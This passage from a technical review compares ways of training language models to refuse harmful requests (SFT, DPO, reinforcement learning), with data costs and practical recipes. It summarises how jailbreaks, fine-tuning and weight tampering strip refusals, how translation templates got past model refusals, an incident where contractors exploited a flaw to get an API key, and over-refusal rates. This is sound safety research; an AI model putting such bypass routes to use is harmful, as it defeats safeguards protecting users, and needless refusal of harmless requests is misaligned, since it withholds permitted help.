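Readers can't use the table to rank SFT against DPO, because the two methods used different starting models and data. But the Mistral rows show no sign that refusals learned through DPO last longer. The DPO models' rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to above 70%, about where the better SFT model ended.

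### What refusals look like inside the model

Studying models' internal states helps explain why refusals can disappear so quickly and return so easily. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two separate directions in their internal states. Jailbreaks can weaken the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both. The harm signal often reappears while the model is writing the harmful answer, too late to affect the opening. Training that ties the two signals together cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without increasing over-refusal.

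Results from Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models are consistent with this. The signal for refusing still grew through the middle layers, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it near the output. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal words' original lead over compliant ones. Because the final layer determines the next word almost directly, the quick recovery after ten examples is better evidence than this figure that the model could still recognise harm.

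Earlier findings suggest that refusal also depends heavily on a few thousand neurons, which is a particular worry for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) ran DPO on 2,000 examples while gradually switching those neurons off, so that other parts of the model had to learn to refuse, and then switched them back on. The average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B's answers under one kind of tampering fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate of ten kinds of disguised request fell from 48.3% to 17.8%, although the training included no such disguises.

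W-DOOR, which trains the model without switching anything off, was much less effective against the same tampering. It reduced a small Gemma model's score from 0.71 to 0.62, while the new method reduced it to 0.23. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily spread refusal through the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko leave out attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful data, so their results don't show whether a more widely spread refusal would survive such fine-tuning.

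Training methods also differ in how they change the model internally, but these differences predict behaviour poorly. Nguyen and colleagues found that SFT and ORPO produce similar refusal directions, while SFT with reasoning produces a different one. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. Yet on StrongREJECT, the Llama model trained with ORPO was far safer than the one trained with SFT, and SFT with reasoning came much closer to ORPO.

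The measurements have some noise. Between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model under the same conditions, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer. Nguyen and colleagues also did not train the models further, so it remains unknown whether the more gradual signal makes reasoned refusals last longer.

### Protection outside the model

Refusals held only in a model's weights may never be durable enough. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient. Classifiers that check requests and answers are separate programs, so they can still block a harmful answer after fine-tuning has removed the model's own refusals. However, they also raise B, as the complaints about Claude Fable 5 showed, and they offer no protection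 once someone runs a downloaded model without them.

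## Choosing methods for a given budget of data

A team can only use a method if it can produce the data the method needs. Testing any method takes both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, even if the training uses neither.

Reported dataset sizes range from a few hundred refusals to the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the team that developed Safe RLHF, falls in between. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) describes DPO training on all 73,907 of its pairs. SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, which removed 32,656 pairs, or 44%. A team that plans to filter this way should therefore collect nearly twice as many pairs as it wants to use.

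Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has some of the fullest public figures on computing. For the 7-billion-parameter assistant, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for DPO and 64 for reinforcement learning. Of those 64, 56 generate answers and eight update the weights, so most of the extra computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the DPO stage on eight GPUs. These counts are only a rough guide to total computing, because the stages run for different lengths of time.

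| Item | Methods that need it | Published amounts | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | All | Four sentences to about 30 lines in the Harvard prompts; 16 principles per stage in Constitutional AI | Whoever decides what the product should refuse |
| Harmful requests | All, for testing; SFT, DPO and RL, for training | 100 to 2,000 in small SFT sets; 182,831 in Constitutional AI | Crowdworkers, subject experts or a language model |
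| Harmless look-alikes | The same | 248 to 1,400 in small SFT sets | A language model, with people checking |
| Demonstrations | SFT, which usually also precedes DPO and RL | 500 to 1,000 refusals plus 20,000 ordinary answers for Bianchi and colleagues; a few thousand on safety for Llama 2 | Expert writers, a stronger model, or the same model with a good prompt |
| Comparisons | DPO and reward models | 20,000 for Zbib and colleagues; 73,907 in PKU-SafeRLHF; 1.4 million for Llama 2 | Crowdworkers or a judge model |
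| Grader | RL against a written policy | 518 hand-labelled answers to tune OpenAI's rule grader | A strong language model, with people checking |
| Test set | All | 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts for Zbib and colleagues | People who know the users and their languages |
| Computing | SFT, DPO and RL | Two GPUs for a small SFT run; 8 to 16 for DPO and 64 for RL on Olmo 3 7B | A cloud provider |

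### Paying people and generating data

Ganguli and colleagues are among the few developers who have published what they paid for this data. They recruited 307 of their 324 crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five attack conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, though the true figure differs a little because the other 17 workers earned $20 an hour. The 17,739 attacks that supplied comparisons for the preference model would have cost $27,000 to $34,000.

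Workers compared two answers at every turn, so a four-turn conversation produced four comparisons at 38 to 48 cents each. That price excludes staff time, computing and any platform fees. It also dates from 2022 and is for ordinary crowdworkers. A pharmacist checking answers about paracetamol would presumably charge more.

In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. A small team could therefore collect useful data with a few good attackers, although the data would overrepresent their favourite tricks. The researchers warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. In surveys, the workers said they enjoyed the task.

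Language models can produce far more requests than people can. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 requests into about 1.8 million validated prompts in 44 languages. Well-aligned models often refuse even to translate a harmful request, and the team's templates got around this problem. At $1.50 each, 1.8 million human-written attacks would cost $2.7 million. But the generated prompts all come from the same 2,500 requests, so they add more variety in wording and language than in types of attack.

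Safety experts who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A team with little money for human checking should probably spend most of it on requests that look harmful but are labelled harmless.

### Human feedback with the filters off

Large developers now collect human feedback on a much bigger scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, or around 2,700 each. Most of this work presumably had nothing to do with refusals.

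During those eleven months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could see what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out people with dangerous aims.

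Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects real progress towards a weapon to take repeated exchanges over weeks. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview model for about two weeks.

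Smaller developers run a similar risk when they collect realistic attacks, because they have to give outsiders access to a model that doesn't yet refuse reliably, often with the filters off. They can reduce it by using a weaker model, reserving the most dangerous topics for vetted staff, and checking that logging still works when the filters are off.

### How open recipes order the stages

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 ran SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Olmo 3 keeps that order. After filtering, its reasoning data included about 90,000 examples from three public safety datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe without the reinforcement learning, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets,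 contributed 10,957 of those examples and 2,203 pairs.

The Olmo team published an overall safety score after each stage for its reasoning models, where higher is better.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

For the 32B model, extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps improved safety far more than the earlier stages had. It is unclear why, since the rewards appear to have covered maths, code, following instructions and general quality, with no separate reward for safety. Over the same steps, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a comparison of ordinary answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

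An outside audit found a less orderly pattern. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to the 7B models at each stage and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe on two benchmarks.

| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
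| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all the improvement in safety. DPO then made both the Instruct and the Think model less safe, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. The Instruct model's increase in unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench could be chance, but its increase from 4.8% to 9.8% on AILuminate's 1,200 prompts is too large for that. The audit's finding about DPO's effect on the Think model conflicts with the Olmo team's, possibly because they used different tests. The audit also didn't measure over-refusal, so DPO may have made the models more willing to answer all requests, not just harmful ones.

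How the team built its preference pairs may have contributed. For some of the Instruct pairs, the team sampled four answers from a pool of models, including two from deliberately weak models, and GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst. Pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's may teach style as much as safety, a problem Wang and colleagues saw with GPT-4o's answers.

The Olmo team also trained some models with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Latif and colleagues found that these models gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench 10.3% of the time after training on following instructions, 35.1% after maths and 55.7% after general tasks, which is worse than the base model. Reinforcement learning that doesn't target refusals is therefore a poor substitute for demonstrations of refusals.

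*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a newer release from the same family, has SFT and DPO stages, but its developers have not yet examined how its changed architecture affects safety.

Frontier developers disclose much less about their recipes. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists human annotation and model-generated data among Anthropic's sources, but the list doesn't show how many refusals the company trains on or at which stage. OpenAI has disclosed that its safety training for o1 and GPT-5 used SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

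### Training with few harmful examples, or none

Latif and colleagues repaired a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. They used evolution strategies, which need no gradients. At each step, the software makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Every copy answers the training requests, a judge model scores the answers, and the software moves the main model's weights towards the changes that scored well. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting values.

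The team trained the model with a system prompt instructing it to refuse harmful requests, so that it would produce some safe answers to reward, and removed the prompt for testing. On 200 harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a maths test barely changed, at 92.5% compared with 93.0%. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same request, left unsafe responses at 15.2% even with 1,000 training requests.

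The method needs fewer requests than GRPO but more grading, since it generated 90,000 answers for the judge to score, compared with GRPO's 19,200. The evidence is preliminary because the same Claude model supplied the rewards and judged the test, and the team had checked earlier versions on the test requests. They also didn't test for over-refusal.

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used no harmful requests in training. They trained models to agree with 45 statements about good traits, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 about bad traits, such as malice. For each statement, an algorithm searches for the change to the model's internal states that would most disrupt the right reply, and the model is trained to give that reply anyway. Training takes five to ten minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for an earlier method that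 used thousands of harmful requests.

After this training, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 5% of plain harmful requests, down from 17%. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 3% of the time, down from 25%. When the team reversed the targets, so that the model agreed with the bad traits, a different attack succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% before training, so the content of the statements seems to matter. The benefit was much smaller on Llama 2, where the rewriting attack's success rate fell only from 15% to 11%.

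The drawback is over-refusal. The trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. Le and colleagues call this better calibrated than the earlier method's 99.6%, but both models refused almost all of these prompts. Without the original model's refusal rate, it is hard to tell how much of the over-refusal the training caused. The trained model's score for conversation quality also fell, from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10.

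Both starting models had already learned to refuse, so someone had collected harmful examples for them. The method may strengthen existing refusals, but there is no evidence that it could teach a base model to refuse. A team using it would still need harmful requests to test whether it worked.

### An operator who can only write a prompt

For an online pharmacy that rents a model and can change only its system prompt, the choice of model may matter more than the prompt's wording. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each complied with 0.4% of harmful requests translated into 60 languages, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of the English originals but 13.7% of the translations, so the pharmacy should test models in its customers' languages.

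A team should test its model with the settings it will use in deployment. When Latif and colleagues switched on reasoning in four sizes of Qwen3, the share of unsafe final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the rise in the largest model could be due to chance.

The pharmacy could then work in this order:

1. Write the test before the prompt. It might have 200 harmful requests, 200 look-alikes such as the paracetamol question, and a few dozen longer conversations. Half of each stays unused until step 4.
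2. Run the working half without a system prompt, to find out which problems the model really has.
3. Write a short policy and add a rule only when the same failure keeps appearing. After each change, measure H and B again and read the answers to the sensitive questions, since an answer can avoid refusing and still leave out the maximum dose.
4. Run the unused half once. If the model fails on none of its 100 harmful requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.
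5. Repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

The prompt has reached its limit when a failure persists across several differently worded instructions, as happened with Claude's tendency to agree that self-harm works, or when every rule that raises H also raises B beyond what the pharmacy can accept. The pharmacy then needs fine-tuning, if the provider offers it, or a different model. If the remaining failures are few but dangerous, a separate filter may be quicker.

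### A small team with a few hundred examples

A team of three with an open assistant model, 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless look-alikes should start with a prompt too, because the prompted model can write their demonstrations. Before training, they set aside 100 requests of each kind for testing. If the model writes four answers to each of the remaining 400 requests, checking all 1,600 takes about 27 hours at a minute each. They discard the bad answers and run SFT on the rest, leaving out the prompt and mixing in ordinary instructions. They can use the sweep described earlier to choose the proportions.

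Next, they use the 200 requests they set aside to compare the new model without the prompt against the old model with it. If the new model does as well on both H and B, they can stop. This check has to use answers the model writes freely, not the training statistics that misled Menezes and colleagues.

If the SFT model falls short, the team has to decide between more demonstrations and DPO. A simple test is to sample eight answers to each training request and count how often they include both a good and a bad one, since those make natural preference pairs. Suppose the model refuses every harmful request 99% of the time and every look-alike 30% of the time. If the samples are independent, the chance of getting both kinds of answer is

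1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸ ≈ 8% for a harmful request, and 1 − 0.7⁸ − 0.3⁸ ≈ 94% for a look-alike.

The 200 harmful training requests would yield about 15 pairs, and the 200 look-alikes about 188. DPO on these pairs would mainly reduce needless refusals, so the team would have to check that H didn't also fall. If the model almost never refuses harmful requests, they will also yield very few pairs, and the team should go back to SFT with more demonstrations.

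Reinforcement learning is worth considering when new examples keep fixing only the cases they resemble. With a grader, the model can practise on thousands of requests that have no written answers. Evolution strategies with 30 requests might be a cheaper trial, if the team can pay for the grading and measures B itself.

### A developer who can run reinforcement learning

A developer with more resources still needs the SFT stage, so that the model produces some good refusals to reward. Olmo 3 used GRPO with a group of eight answers per request. If a model refuses 1% of the time, all eight answers will comply in 92% of groups. A grader that checks only for refusal will then give all eight the same score, and the algorithm will have nothing to learn from. Before starting, the developer should measure how many training requests get mixed results. If there are too few, more demonstrations or a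 temporary system prompt can help.

Next, people label a few hundred answers, and the developer compares the grader's scores with those labels, separately for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them. On the harmless requests, a helpful answer should score above a refusal nearly every time.

Whether to run DPO before reinforcement learning is less clear. The Olmo team found that reinforcement learning improved its reasoning model more after DPO than directly after SFT, but the outside audit found that DPO made the 7B models less safe. A developer can keep the SFT version, run a short trial of reinforcement learning from both it and the DPO version, and compare the resulting models on H and B.

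During the main run, a second judge not used in the reward should score saved versions of the model. If the reward keeps rising while the second judge's scores level off or B starts to climb, the developer should stop and correct the grader. There is no standard number of steps, and the 32B Olmo model was still improving at 2,300. Testing this often takes a lot of computing; the Olmo team spent 10% to 20% of its computing on evaluation while developing its recipe.

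The developer should then run the full set of tests on the final model, including jailbreaks, long conversations, and runs with and without the system prompt, and repeat them after later training on maths or code. If the grader gives two answers the same score but people consistently prefer one, the policy is missing something, and paid comparisons can help to find it. If a determined attacker can still get seriously dangerous help after several rounds of training, the developer should add classifiers outside the model before release.
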